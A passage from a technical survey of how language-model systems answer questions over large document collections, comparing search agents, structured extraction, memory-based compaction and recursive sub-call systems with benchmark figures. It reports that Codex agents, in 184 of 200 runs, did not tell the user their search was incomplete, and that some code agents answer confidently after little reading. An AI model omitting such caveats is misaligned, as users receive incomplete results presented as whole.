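The Codex agents mostly searched, while Opus 5.5 usually divided the corpus among sub-agents that read it. Reading found more of the matches, and its advantage grew with the size of the corpus. With a tenth of each collection, the two Codex agents had a recall of 80.0% and 84.3%. With the whole collection, their recall fell to 48.4% and 53.1%, while that of Opus 5.5 fell from 84.2% to 81.2%. GPT-6-Luna, a much weaker model, had nearly the same recall as Opus 5.5 because a program made it read every document, but it also returned many more wrong matches.

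In the largest collection, the agents had to find pairs in which a statement contradicts a passage. GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 of the 290,956 pairs, wrote rules to detect signs of contradiction such as negation and mismatched numbers, and ran the rules on the rest. The text of 99% of the pairs never entered its context. It returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were correct, but the collection contained about 11,600 contradictory pairs.

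Rules like these fail when the evidence doesn't look unusual. When GPT-6-Astra checked claims against tables and text, it filtered the claims by how many words they shared with the evidence. One false claim swapped the ratings that two reviewers gave. Both ratings still appeared in the evidence, so the rule discarded the claim.

The agents could usually recognise a match when they read it. Given 100 documents, half of them matches, all three had an average F1 score of at least 92.9%. False alarms hurt precision less when half the documents match, so this sample is easier in that respect. Still, the result suggests that the main problem for the Codex agents was deciding what to read.

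In 184 of 200 runs, the Codex agents also didn't tell the user in their final message that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs. An analyst who received a list from Codex would have little reason to suspect that a third of the companies were missing.

### Building a table before the questions arrive

If the documents all describe the same kind of thing, a system can extract the facts in advance. In S-RAG, by Koshorek and colleagues, a model chooses the columns of a table based on 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions, then fills in a row for every document in the collection. When a question arrives, a model translates it into SQL and the database calculates the answer, much as Lu and colleagues produced CorpusQA's answer key.

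On Hotels, a set of 193 questions about 350 invented hotel pages, S-RAG answered 51.8% correctly when a model chose the columns of its table and 89.9% when people chose them. Ordinary retrieval, which passed 40 chunks to the model, scored 33.1%. OpenAI's file-search service scored 18.4%, even though it could search several times. Reading as many of the pages as fit in the context window scored 47.3%, higher than ordinary retrieval and file search but lower than S-RAG.

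The table is useful only if it has the right columns in consistent units. On aggregation questions about real financial filings, S-RAG scored 72.5% with columns chosen by people but 23.4% with columns chosen by a model, compared with 59.8% for ordinary retrieval. In one case, the version with model-chosen columns recorded capital expenditure as "1" for two companies, meaning 1 million for one and 1 billion for the other.

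### Exact operations at question time

*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) extracts values after the question arrives, so it doesn't need to choose columns in advance. It gives an agent tools that work on named sets of documents. The agent starts with one set containing the whole corpus. Each filter splits a set into the documents that match a text pattern and those that don't, and keeps both. The agent can combine sets by union, intersection and difference. It can also extract a number, date or list from each document and have a program count, add or average the results.

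Suppose the analyst asks for the average revenue of the companies audited by Ernst & Young. The agent could proceed like this:

1. It filters the corpus for "Ernst & Young" and gets 70 reports. Some of these only mention the firm, so it applies a narrower pattern based on the wording of the auditor's signature, which leaves 58.
2. It reads a few of the excluded reports, finds that some signatures say "EY", and adds those reports with a second filter and a union. The set now has 64 reports.
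3. It extracts the figure after "revenue" from each report. The tool reports that it found a value in only 59 of the 64.
4. It reads some of the other five, sees that they say "turnover", and corrects the pattern.
5. A program averages the 64 figures.

Ordinary search gives no warning like the one in step 3. The tool can report that five values are missing because it has checked every document in a known set.

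Hasson and colleagues use "exact" to mean that every set contains all the documents that match its pattern, and that every calculation covers the whole set. But the agent chooses the pattern, and the tools can't guarantee that a pattern such as "signed by Ernst & Young" matches every report it should.

ScalableRAG and the systems it was compared with all used GPT-4.1. The tests covered the 350 hotel pages, a smaller set of 50 pages with 138 questions, and the transcripts of 75 US congressional hearings with 100 questions. The scoring gives partial credit for lists, but a count has to be exactly right.

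| System | 50 hotels | 350 hotels | Hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScalableRAG, no preparation | 71.7 | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| ScalableRAG, with a light index | 73.2 | 62.4 | 83.5 |
| S-RAG, columns chosen by a model | 35.5 | 46.6 | 74.0 |
| A-RAG, a search agent | 31.5 | 22.0 | 78.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 76.0 |
| Basic retrieval, 100 passages | 30.8 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| GraphRAG | 1.5 | 1.0 | 35.5 |

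Most of ScalableRAG's large lead on the hotel questions seems to come from the named sets. When Hasson and colleagues removed these sets but kept the pattern search, the score on the 50 hotels fell from 71.7 to 38.4. The gaps on the hearings are much smaller, probably because 69 of the 100 hearing questions concern a single hearing. On four benchmarks of more conventional questions, ScalableRAG averaged 74.8 and A-RAG 74.6, so the extra tools didn't make ordinary search worse.

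The comparison has no baseline in which the model reads every page, though. The 350 hotel pages total only about 209,000 tokens, so GPT-4.1 could have read them all in one call. CorpusQA suggests that such a baseline might have performed well.

ScalableRAG also scored 81.5 on multi-hop questions over a corpus of 5 million documents, where basic retrieval scored 16.3. The test did not include aggregation questions. In a corpus of that size, the agent can normally create a new set of at most 1,000 documents and 10 megabytes of text, so counting tens of thousands of matching documents would be difficult unless the system had already indexed a suitable pattern.

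ScalableRAG is as much offloading as retrieval, since its programs can inspect the whole corpus. It avoids the limit on chunks, but the evidence must still be identifiable by a text pattern. Hotel pages and official transcripts suit it well because they repeat the same facts in similar ways. The analyst's cash-flow question would be harder, since the tools compare an extracted value with a fixed threshold, not with a second value from the same report. No single pattern identifies a company that is running out of cash, so a model would still have to read the reports.

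## Can a summary keep what turns out to matter later?

A memory agent reads every passage, so it won't skip one as a search can. But it has to decide what to write down from each passage before it has read the rest of the corpus, and sometimes it can't yet tell what will matter.

Suppose the 300 reports are in alphabetical order and the analyst asks a memory agent which firm audits Northwick's largest customer. The agent soon reaches the report of Brackley Stores, which names its auditor. Nothing yet connects Brackley Stores with Northwick, so the agent has no more reason to record this auditor than any other. More than a hundred reports later, Northwick's report names Brackley Stores as its largest customer. The agent now knows that it needed Brackley Stores' auditor, but it can't go back to the earlier report. The same question would be easy in reverse alphabetical order, because the agent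 would read Northwick's report before Brackley Stores'.

Critics of compaction think problems like this make a running memory unreliable. Supporters can point out that moving the key facts around in the text hardly changed MemAgent's score.

### Three ways to lose a fact

A running memory can lose a fact through lack of room, through rewriting, or through late relevance.

The simplest problem is lack of room. Answering the analyst's question about pairs of companies, for example, takes more notes than MemAgent's memory can hold. A larger memory solves this until the corpus grows.

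Each time an agent rewrites its summary, it can drop a fact it had already recorded, even when it has room to keep it. As with the running count, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 at each rewrite, a fact from the start of the corpus has a 55% chance of surviving 600 rewrites. A fact from halfway through goes through only 300 rewrites and has a 74% chance of surviving.

MemAgent's results allow a rough estimate of how often rewriting loses a fact. If rewriting caused all of the trained model's 9.4-point decline on the longest texts, and each answer depended on one fact in a random position, the model lost that fact about once in 2,700 rewrites. The untrained agent's much steeper decline implies a loss about once in 70 rewrites, if its chunks were the same length. Training can evidently make such losses rare, at least for facts that the model identifies as important.

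In cases of late relevance, such as the Brackley Stores problem, the agent never records the fact, or deliberately drops it, because nothing it has read so far makes the fact look useful. More reliable copying doesn't help. A larger memory helps only if the agent hedges, for example by recording every auditor in case one matters. At about 10 tokens per company, that would take 3,000 tokens, so hedging can quickly fill the memory.

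### The deaths aboard the *Demeter*

*Realize What Matters* includes a worked example from Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries, newspaper cuttings and other documents whose writers each know only part of the story. The researchers split it into 46 documents totaling 220,000 tokens and asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. The answer is 13, including all nine people aboard the ship *Demeter*.

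In the ship's log, the captain lists a crew of five hands, two mates, a cook and himself. He then reports the others disappearing, starting with a man called Petrofsky on 16 July, until he is alone in early August. The log never names Dracula. The crew see a tall, thin, pale stranger, and a reader has to match him with a similar description of Dracula in another character's diary.

MemAgent read the log early. After the second chunk, its memory contained notes that Petrofsky, Olgaren and other crew members had disappeared, that the crew blamed a strange man, and that the captain planned to tie himself to the wheel. It also contained a note that the text didn't mention Dracula killing them. By chunk 19, the memory described the disappearances as unexplained, though probably related to Dracula. After chunk 42, the last one, it no longer mentioned them.

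The model likely dropped the deaths because chunk after chunk gave it no firm reason to keep them, while newer events had to fit in the same space. Careless copying probably isn't the cause, since at the rate estimated above, a fact would survive 40 rewrites more than 98% of the time.

The captain's death is harder still, because no single document reports it. The log ends with him alive and planning to tie his hands to the wheel when his strength fails. A newspaper then reports that the ship has arrived with a corpse lashed to the helm, but it doesn't name the dead man. A reader with both documents can tell that the corpse is the captain, but one who summarises the log alone will probably write that he survived, and may leave out his plan, which is the one detail that identifies the body. StructRAG, a system that turns each document into a table separately, listed missing men in its table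 for the log but left out the captain's plan.

Keeping the original text doesn't guarantee that a model will connect the relevant facts either. An RLM found the log by searching for a phrase and passed it to a sub-call, which counted eight deaths, on the grounds that the captain was still alive at the end. The root used that number in its answer without comparing the log with the newspaper. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model behind most of the systems, also got the answer wrong when it had the whole novel in its window. Of the ten systems tested, only the researchers' own R3Con, which summarises every document a second time with the other summaries in view, found all 13 victims.

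R3Con's designers chose this single question, and MemAgent ran on its own, older 14-billion-parameter model. The question is a clear example of late relevance, but it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

### How short can a summary be?

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, work out how long a compacted text has to be, whatever method produces it. They describe compaction as a game in which an adversary supplies a set of items, such as the facts in a conversation, and a player shortens them to fit a budget. The player then receives a question and must answer it from the shortened version alone.

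The game has two versions. In the selection game, the player can only choose which items to keep or drop, as a coding agent does when it clears old tool results. In the generation game, the player can write any message that fits the budget, such as a summary.

The main theorem connects the generation game with a much older problem. Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice doesn't know the question, but she has to send Bob a single message from which he can answer it. Theorists call the length of the shortest message that keeps the error rate at or below ε the one-way communication complexity, written R(ε). Alice is in the position of the summariser and Bob is in the position of the model that later reads the summary, so the smallest workable budget is

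B(ε) = R(ε)

The proof is short, because a compaction method and a message protocol consist of the same two functions. One turns the data into a message, and the other turns the message and the question into an answer. The theorem is useful because researchers already know R(ε) for many kinds of questions.

The theorem assumes that the player compacts the text only once and that whoever picks the question hasn't seen the result. If the text and question come from a known distribution, ε is the average error. Otherwise, ε has to hold for every possible text and question. The theorem concerns information, not computation, so a good enough summary may exist that no language model could write or read. The lower bounds are firmer because no model, however capable, can succeed with a shorter message. Repeated compaction can only discard more information, but nobody has worked out how fast the errors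 grow.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that selection sometimes needs more space than generation. Suppose a text contains some of 256 possible items, each with an 8-bit name, and the question is which ones it contains. A generated message can use one bit per possible item to mark it as present or absent, or 256 bits in total. A selection method that never makes a mistake has to produce a different output for every possible set, using only items from that set. It therefore has to keep every item in the text, which takes up to 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits. In general, with *n* possible items, where *n* is a power of two and at least 4, generation needs *n* bits and selection needs *n* log₂ *n*.

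The argument extends to a memory agent that knows the question but hasn't read the whole text. The chunks it has read are Alice's data, and the unread chunks are part of what Bob holds. Halfway through the reports, Northwick's report could still name any of the 150 companies already read, so the memory must be able to supply the auditor of each one. If there are 20 equally common auditors, that takes 150 × log₂ 20, or about 650 bits. Each token from a 150,000-token vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so an ideal code would need only about 40 tokens, provided the reader knew the order of the companies. In plain English the same list would take about 1,500 tokens, which is more than MemAgent's whole memory. In this example, the memory is too small because of the way models write, not because of any hard limit.

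An experiment by the same researchers suggests that models use their space badly even when told what kind of question to expect. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. The instructions said the summary would have to show whether a given address was on the list, and could take any form. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters. The researchers then asked 200 questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses on the list.

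| What the answers relied on | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The full list in the window | 2% |
| Theoretical minimum for about 14,000 bits | 26% |
| A Bloom filter of the same size | 32% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Claude's summary, three runs | 50.5%, 53.5%, 55.5% |

A Bloom filter is a compact table of bits that programs use to check whether an item is on a list. Claude's summaries instead described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, Wikipedia articles and sites about hockey in Montreal. These descriptions don't help tell one Wikipedia article from another.

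The test is harsh, because 14,000 bits is less than one bit per address, and few people need to remember 15,000 arbitrary strings. But an agent able to run code could have built the Bloom filter or saved the list to a file.

### Questions that arrive after the text is gone

In the analyst's case, a detail can also become relevant later because of a new question. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, shortened texts to suit one question and then asked others. Their main test used 300 paragraphs of 6 to 20 sentences and 3,355 questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Only the first question about each paragraph was available when the paragraph was shortened.

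GPT-6-Luna rated how likely each sentence was to be needed for the known question, and a program kept the top quarter. In the control, the program kept a random quarter. GPT-6-Luna then judged whether proposed answers were correct. Answering "no" every time on this task scores 55.6%.

With the full text, the model scored 89% on both the known question and the hidden ones. With the chosen sentences, it scored 77% on the known question and 67% on the hidden ones, compared with 67% and 68% with random sentences. Choosing sentences for one question was therefore no better for the others than deleting sentences at random.

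That average combines two opposite effects. Compared with random deletion, scores were 4.3 points higher on hidden questions that shared evidence with the known one and 2.9 points lower on those that shared none. In one paragraph about the poet Pushkin, the known question was whether he was a published and recognised author. The model kept only the two sentences about his early success, so the remaining text couldn't answer a hidden question about what happened to him in 1820. Random deletion happened to keep the relevant sentence, which described his transfer from the capital.

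Yao and colleagues also tested LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words without reference to any question, and summaries written by two models. All the methods in the table kept about a quarter of the tokens.

| What remained of the text | Score on hidden questions, compared with random sentences |
|---|---|
| Sentences chosen for the known question | −0.4 |
| Summary for the known question, by Qwen3.8-Flash | −2.9 |
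| Summary for the known question, by GPT-6.1-Sol | +0.9 |
| General summary, by Qwen3.8-Flash | +7.6 |
| General summary, by GPT-6.1-Sol | +10.9 |
| Words chosen by LLMLingua-2 | +12.1 |

With summaries written for the known question, GPT-6-Luna scored about 89% on that question, as high as with the full text. A developer who tested only that question would conclude that the summaries had lost nothing.

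LLMLingua-2 did best on the hidden questions, partly because it mostly drops words such as "the" and "of". It kept 48% of the meaningful words in the evidence, compared with 26% for random sentences. Even so, it recovered only a little over half of what random deletion had lost.

The ranking changed when the later questions needed exact details. In recordings of customer-service agents, the task was to identify the order number, product code or similar identifier that the agent used at a later step. On these later steps, keeping text chosen for the next step scored 22.3 points higher than random deletion, while LLMLingua-2's lead of 4.0 points was within the margin of error. The chosen text contained the right identifier for 66.4% of the hidden questions, compared with 52.3% for LLMLingua-2. Deleting words is risky here because part of an order number is useless.

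If the analyst plans to ask several different questions, these results favour ReadAgent's gists, which are written without a question in mind, over MemAgent's question-specific memory. The MultiRC paragraphs are far shorter than 300 annual reports, but this is useful because it separates the choice of what to keep from the difficulty of reading a long text.

One safeguard is to keep the full text and reread it when the summary isn't enough, but the model has to detect that something is missing. Yao and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna rate whether the shortened text contained enough to answer each hidden question, and then answer the lowest-rated quarter from the full text. Accuracy rose from 67% to 74%. Rereading for a random quarter of the questions gave most of that improvement, so using the model's ratings to choose the questions added little.

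### Keeping the old notes

*Look Back to Reason Forward* introduces ReMemR1, a memory agent that saves every version of its memory and can search them. After each chunk, the model writes a new memory and also a short search request. Before the next update, a program finds the old memory that contains the largest share of the request's words and adds it to the prompt. MemAgent's update, mₖ = f(mₖ₋₁, cₖ, q), becomes

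(mₖ, rₖ) = f(mₖ₋₁, cₖ, q, h)

where rₖ is the new request and h is the old memory that best matches the previous one. The training also gives a small reward at each step when the memory or the search result contains more of the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to learn from the final result alone.

The table compares the two agents, both built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained on HotpotQA. Neither was trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark.

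| Articles in the text | 50 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, MemAgent | 81.8 | 77.0 | 72.1 | 75.8 |
| HotpotQA, ReMemR1 | 82.3 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, MemAgent | 61.7 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, ReMemR1 | 63.9 | 54.5 | 45.4 | 50.3 |

At 6,400 articles, looking back raised scores by about 5 points on each benchmark. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain was 7.3 points on HotpotQA and 11.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But the model has to learn what to search for. When the researchers gave the smaller MemAgent a search that always used the original question as the query, its HotpotQA score at 400 articles fell from 68.8% to 60.9%.

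ReMemR1 searches its old notes and not the original text, which limits what it can recover. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to determine which film's director died first, that of *Is There Justice?* or *The Barrier of Flames*. The first chunk MemAgent read gave 1944 as the year Stuart Paton, a director, died. MemAgent left this out of its memory because nothing yet connected Paton to the question. The third chunk identified him as the director of *Is There Justice?* and also gave 1954 as the year a Jack Harvey died. Only the fourth chunk identified Harvey as the director of *The Barrier of Flames*. MemAgent had recorded neither date and guessed wrong. Searching its old notes would not have recovered either one.

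A simpler remedy is never to erase anything. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web agents to add a note to a growing list at every step. They compared these agents with others that, like MemAgent, rewrote a single memory each time. They tested both on WebArena Lite, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the agents that kept every note completed 36.9% of the tasks and the rewriting agents completed 32.8%. With the 27B version, they completed 48.8% and 46.8%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

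One task asked which reviewers mentioned that a product resisted fingerprints. The rewriting agent recorded the name of one reviewer, Rachel. When it found a second, T. Gannon, it wrote a new memory that left Rachel out. Two names take up almost no space, and it was already clear that both mattered, so the loss came entirely from rewriting the memory.

The rewriting agents also lost error messages. When a website rejected an action, a mention of the error remained in memory two steps later in 25.6% of cases and five steps later in 0.8%. Some of this loss is harmless, because an agent that has corrected a mistake may no longer need the message. But the rewriting agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agents that kept every note.

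Savadikar and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to learn to copy reliably, and they have good evidence. When they trained the rewriting agent on examples that a second model had checked for lost information, its score with the 9B model rose from 32.8% to 35.6%. An agent that keeps every note scores slightly higher without the extra checking.

Doing this for a corpus would be harder. If a memory agent added a 100-token note after each of 600 chunks, the list would reach 60,000 tokens. A modern window can hold that, but rereading the list at every step would take about 18 million tokens in total, or six times the length of the corpus. The list would also contain only what the agent had chosen to record, so Paton's date of death would still be missing.

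### Why MemAgent's own test found no such loss

In MemAgent's position test, some facts had to survive about 90 rewrites. The test is good evidence that a trained agent doesn't lose facts through repeated rewriting. It is weaker evidence that the agent keeps facts whose importance only becomes clear later, because the test varied where the facts were but not how easy it was to tell that they mattered.

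HotpotQA is also easier in this respect because its questions leave plenty of room in the memory for guesses, such as the New York songwriting team in the logged run. Guessing like this would sometimes save a fact whose importance became clear only later, but it would work much less well with 300 auditors.

Rewriting loss should increase with every chunk, whereas late relevance should become a problem as soon as two linked facts fall in different chunks and get little worse after that. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, MemAgent lost 14 points as the input grew from 50 to 400 articles (about 2 to 12 chunks), but only 3 more from 400 to 6,400. That looks more like late relevance, although the extra articles may also have contained more misleading passages.

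*Look Back to Reason Forward* tests this more directly. The researchers placed the facts more than half the text apart, in the reverse of the order a reader would need them. MemAgent did much worse than ReMemR1 in this arrangement, but the paper shows the scores only in a chart.

MemAgent does worse still when an answer needs many facts. Li, Zheng and colleagues (*HMARS*, 2026) wrote 195 questions about documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens. Each needs evidence from at least four separate passages, and 8.6 on average. MemAgent-14B answered about 3% correctly, while GPT-5.1 answered about 69% when it read the whole document. On 120 conversations with 5 to 9 key facts each, the gap was much smaller, with MemAgent-14B at 65.8% and GPT-5.1 at 80.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that compresses as it reads can lose fine details when evidence is spread over many non-adjacent passages.

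This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because MemAgent's small model from 2024 also had to write the answers. At 5,000 tokens per chunk, these documents have only 4 to 24 chunks, so rewriting should lose little information. MemAgent may have failed to recognise the evidence, or recorded it but reasoned badly about it.

The tests in *Realize What Matters* leave the same doubt. On Loong, a benchmark of questions about sets of papers, financial reports and legal cases, MemAgent-14B answered 42.1% of the questions that depend on finding evidence in one document, but fewer than 1% of those that require a chain of reasoning across documents. A-RAG, a search agent running on a much newer model, answered only 1.3% of the chain questions, so their difficulty isn't specific to running memories.

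HMARS, the system that Li and colleagues propose, rereads every part of the document once it has the question. Before that, a small model summarises each region, and a larger one combines the summaries and notes possible links between regions. When a question arrives, the larger model uses these notes to write a hint for each region, such as a name to look for. A model then checks every region's pages against the question and the hint, and GPT-5.1 answers from the original wording of the selected pages. HMARS answered about 80% of the 195 questions correctly, compared with about 76% for ordinary retrieval of 20 passages. This narrow lead is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions for which retrieval tends to miss much of the evidence.

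## Can a model work out for itself how to inspect the material?

An offloading system can't lose the name of Brackley Stores' auditor, because all 300 reports stay in their files. Once the model reads who Northwick's largest customer is, it can open that customer's report and find the auditor, but it has to choose to do so. For the cash-flow question, it must also decide how to divide the reports among sub-calls, what to ask each one, and how to combine the replies.

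Critics of offloading think models are too unreliable at choosing how to inspect the material, and that a fixed procedure is safer. In MemAgent, for instance, the harness supplies every chunk in order, so the model can't skip one. Supporters answer that models can learn to plan their reading.

### How a plan goes wrong

The simplest mistake is not reading the material. Codex, for example, looked for contradictions by searching for words such as "not". A model can also stop too soon. Zhang and colleagues print a run in which Qwen3-Coder had to say which of two labels was more common among 3,182 short questions. The counting program in the log stopped at 1,000. The answer was still right, because 1,000 questions are often enough to show which label is more common, but the same program would have given a wrong total if the task had required one.

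*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) groups the errors of agents that answer questions about source code under six causes. One is answering confidently after little or no reading. Others include searches that never reach the right file and sub-agents whose results the main agent can't use. In some failures, the agent claims that the code in question doesn't exist.

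Even a model that reads everything can divide the work wrongly. Suppose the analyst wants to know how many audit firms have a majority of clients that took in more cash from financing than from operations. If the root gives each sub-call ten reports, each sub-call needs to return, for every audit firm, the number of its clients in the batch and the number that qualify. The root has to work this out before it hands out the reports. If it instead has each sub-call answer the question for its own batch and adds up the answers, the total can be wrong, because one firm's clients will appear in many different batches. For example, if three of a firm's five clients in one batch qualify and one of its six in another, the first sub-call counts the firm and the second doesn't. Across both batches only 4 of the 11 clients qualify, so the firm shouldn't count.

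Cuts in the wrong place cause a different error. If the model cuts the corpus every 10,000 tokens instead of between reports, a cut can separate a company's two cash figures, so neither sub-call can compare them.

Combining the replies can also go wrong. To find the ten most common words in the corpus, a model might ask each sub-call for the top ten in its batch. A word that ranks eleventh in every batch would never appear in the replies, even if it were the most common word overall.

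Finally, a model can delegate too much. In the run with 3,182 questions, Qwen3-Coder made 382 sub-calls in one step, while GPT-5 makes about ten on a simple task like this. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls on the OOLONG questions it answered correctly.

### The first plan

The RLM in these experiments had help with planning. Its instructions tell the model to look through the entire text, and they include several short example programs. One goes through a book section by section and keeps notes. Another splits a text into ten pieces, asks the same question about each, and combines the answers in a final sub-call.

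Zhang and colleagues varied these examples on OOLONG with GPT-5 and sorted the runs by how the model first tried to divide the task. Including examples, even ones unrelated to the task, greatly improved both the first attempt and the final score. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first plan, but the first plan still affected the overall result.

A more direct test of the value of good advice used GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent steps. The root was advised to have a sub-call list the steps, solve each step in a separate sub-call, check every answer before using it, and do no mathematics itself.

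| Method, with GPT-5.2 | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with advice | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without advice, the RLM did very well on logic and chess but much worse than a direct answer on mathematics and computer science. With advice, it did best in every subject. GPT-5.2 could evidently carry out plans that it often didn't find by itself. According to the advice, models that try to solve the problems in the programming session score about 0%, which may explain the unadvised RLM's score of 5.6 in mathematics. These problems test long reasoning rather than reading a large corpus, but an RLM has to make the same kind of plan for both.

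A bad first plan does less damage if the model can start again. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026) proposes running the same model several times in a row, each time as a new root. Each root receives the question, the text and the earlier roots' saved results, but not their full conversations, so it can correct a mistake without first reading all the reasoning that led to it.

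### Sub-calls that make their own plans

At depths greater than 1, sub-calls have to plan their own share of the work too. Zhang and colleagues tried depths of 1, 2 and 3 on their four main tasks:

| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 67 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 70 |
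| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 41 |

GPT-5 improved with greater depth, mostly on OOLONG-Pairs, although that test has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse on average, and its OOLONG score fell by almost half at depth 2.

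Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which are invalid Python code that won't run. Qwen3-Coder made many more of them than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. At depth 1, the root receives the error message and can try again. At greater depths, every sub-call that writes code can also fail this way and return a useless reply to the root. If ten sub-calls each have a 10% chance of failing this way, all ten will succeed about 35% of the time.

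That can't be the full explanation, because at depth 2 the same model gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus, or about 35 of the 150 questions. Perhaps failed sub-calls matter less there because a single good reply can be enough to answer a question, whereas counting requires every reply.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) makes each sub-call a complete coding agent that can open files, run code and plan. The main agent writes a script that starts many of these agents in parallel. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.36% on 199 OOLONG-synth questions about texts of up to 4 million tokens, compared with 71.75% for Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89.77%. So sub-calls that can plan their own work can help a great deal when the model is good at coding.

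### A less successful reproduction

In the March 2026 reproduction, Wang also tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 at depth 2 and found no benefit from the second level.

| Test and model | Direct reading | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| *Seconds per question* | *3.6* | *89.3* | *344.5* |
| Single needle, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
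| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

An RLM was also far slower than direct reading on the needle test. Kimi K2 took up to 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2.

Some of the errors are strange. One needle question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which correspond to unusually stable atomic nuclei. On an OOLONG question, it spent over 12 minutes writing out its labels and tallies step by step and never gave the answer in the required form.

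Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because each score comes from one run of 20 questions. From depth 1 to depth 2, DeepSeek's score fell by three questions on the needle test and Kimi K2's fell by one on OOLONG. There is clearer evidence that using an RLM at all lowers scores, at least for DeepSeek on the needle test, where it got six fewer questions right at depth 2 than without an RLM. But GPT-5 scored 100% on that test both with and without an RLM in the original experiments, so using one doesn't always lower scores.

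All of Kimi K2's RLM runs failed at first because the harness couldn't find the answer among the model's reasoning notes, so Wang rewrote that part of the harness. Some of the remaining errors may be due more to an unfamiliar harness than to recursion itself.

### Training the root

None of these models had been trained to act as an RLM, so supporters can argue that training would improve the results. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had been a poor RLM because it was weak at coding. They reasoned that only the root model needs to learn a new skill, since a sub-call is an ordinary request.

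They first ran the much larger Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, another benchmark of long texts, which produced 2,250 runs. They discarded those that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072, and trained the small model to imitate what the root did at each remaining turn. Before training, a program corrected common mistakes in the examples. In 16% of turns, for instance, the larger model had misused the command for giving a final answer.

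The training took only 48 GPU-hours. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, was more than three times as fast as the untrained model used as an RLM, and its scores on the four main tasks were higher by a median of 28.3% in relative terms. On OOLONG, where the untrained RLM scored 24.0, a gain of that size would be about 7 points. Still, the training tasks came from a different benchmark, so the model seems to have learned something general about working in the session.

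Imitation limits a model to plans its teacher already uses, while reinforcement learning lets it try its own. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce two passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model also improved at finding and reproducing eight passages in texts of up to 1 million tokens. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach agents when to hand work to copies of themselves and what to tell those copies. The trained agents could handle tasks too long for their context windows and much harder than the ones they had trained on.

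### Two tools and 8,000 tokens

Sandlund removed almost everything from the harness to see whether training could replace it. The model has two tools. One returns the text between two positions in the document. The other starts a fresh copy of the model with an instruction and returns only its final answer. Every copy has the same tools and a window of 8,000 tokens, and its run ends if it exceeds the window. The model has no programming session, so it has to do all the counting and combining itself.

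Models that hadn't been trained to use these tools used them badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B called sub-agents only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read a whole document that was too long for the context window, or passed the entire question to a sub-agent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 did divide the document, but it created enormous trees of sub-agents, spent $300 on a 100-question test, and counted too many items. Sandlund's explanation is that an RLM can draw on everything a model has learned about programming, but ordinary training doesn't teach a model to divide a text.

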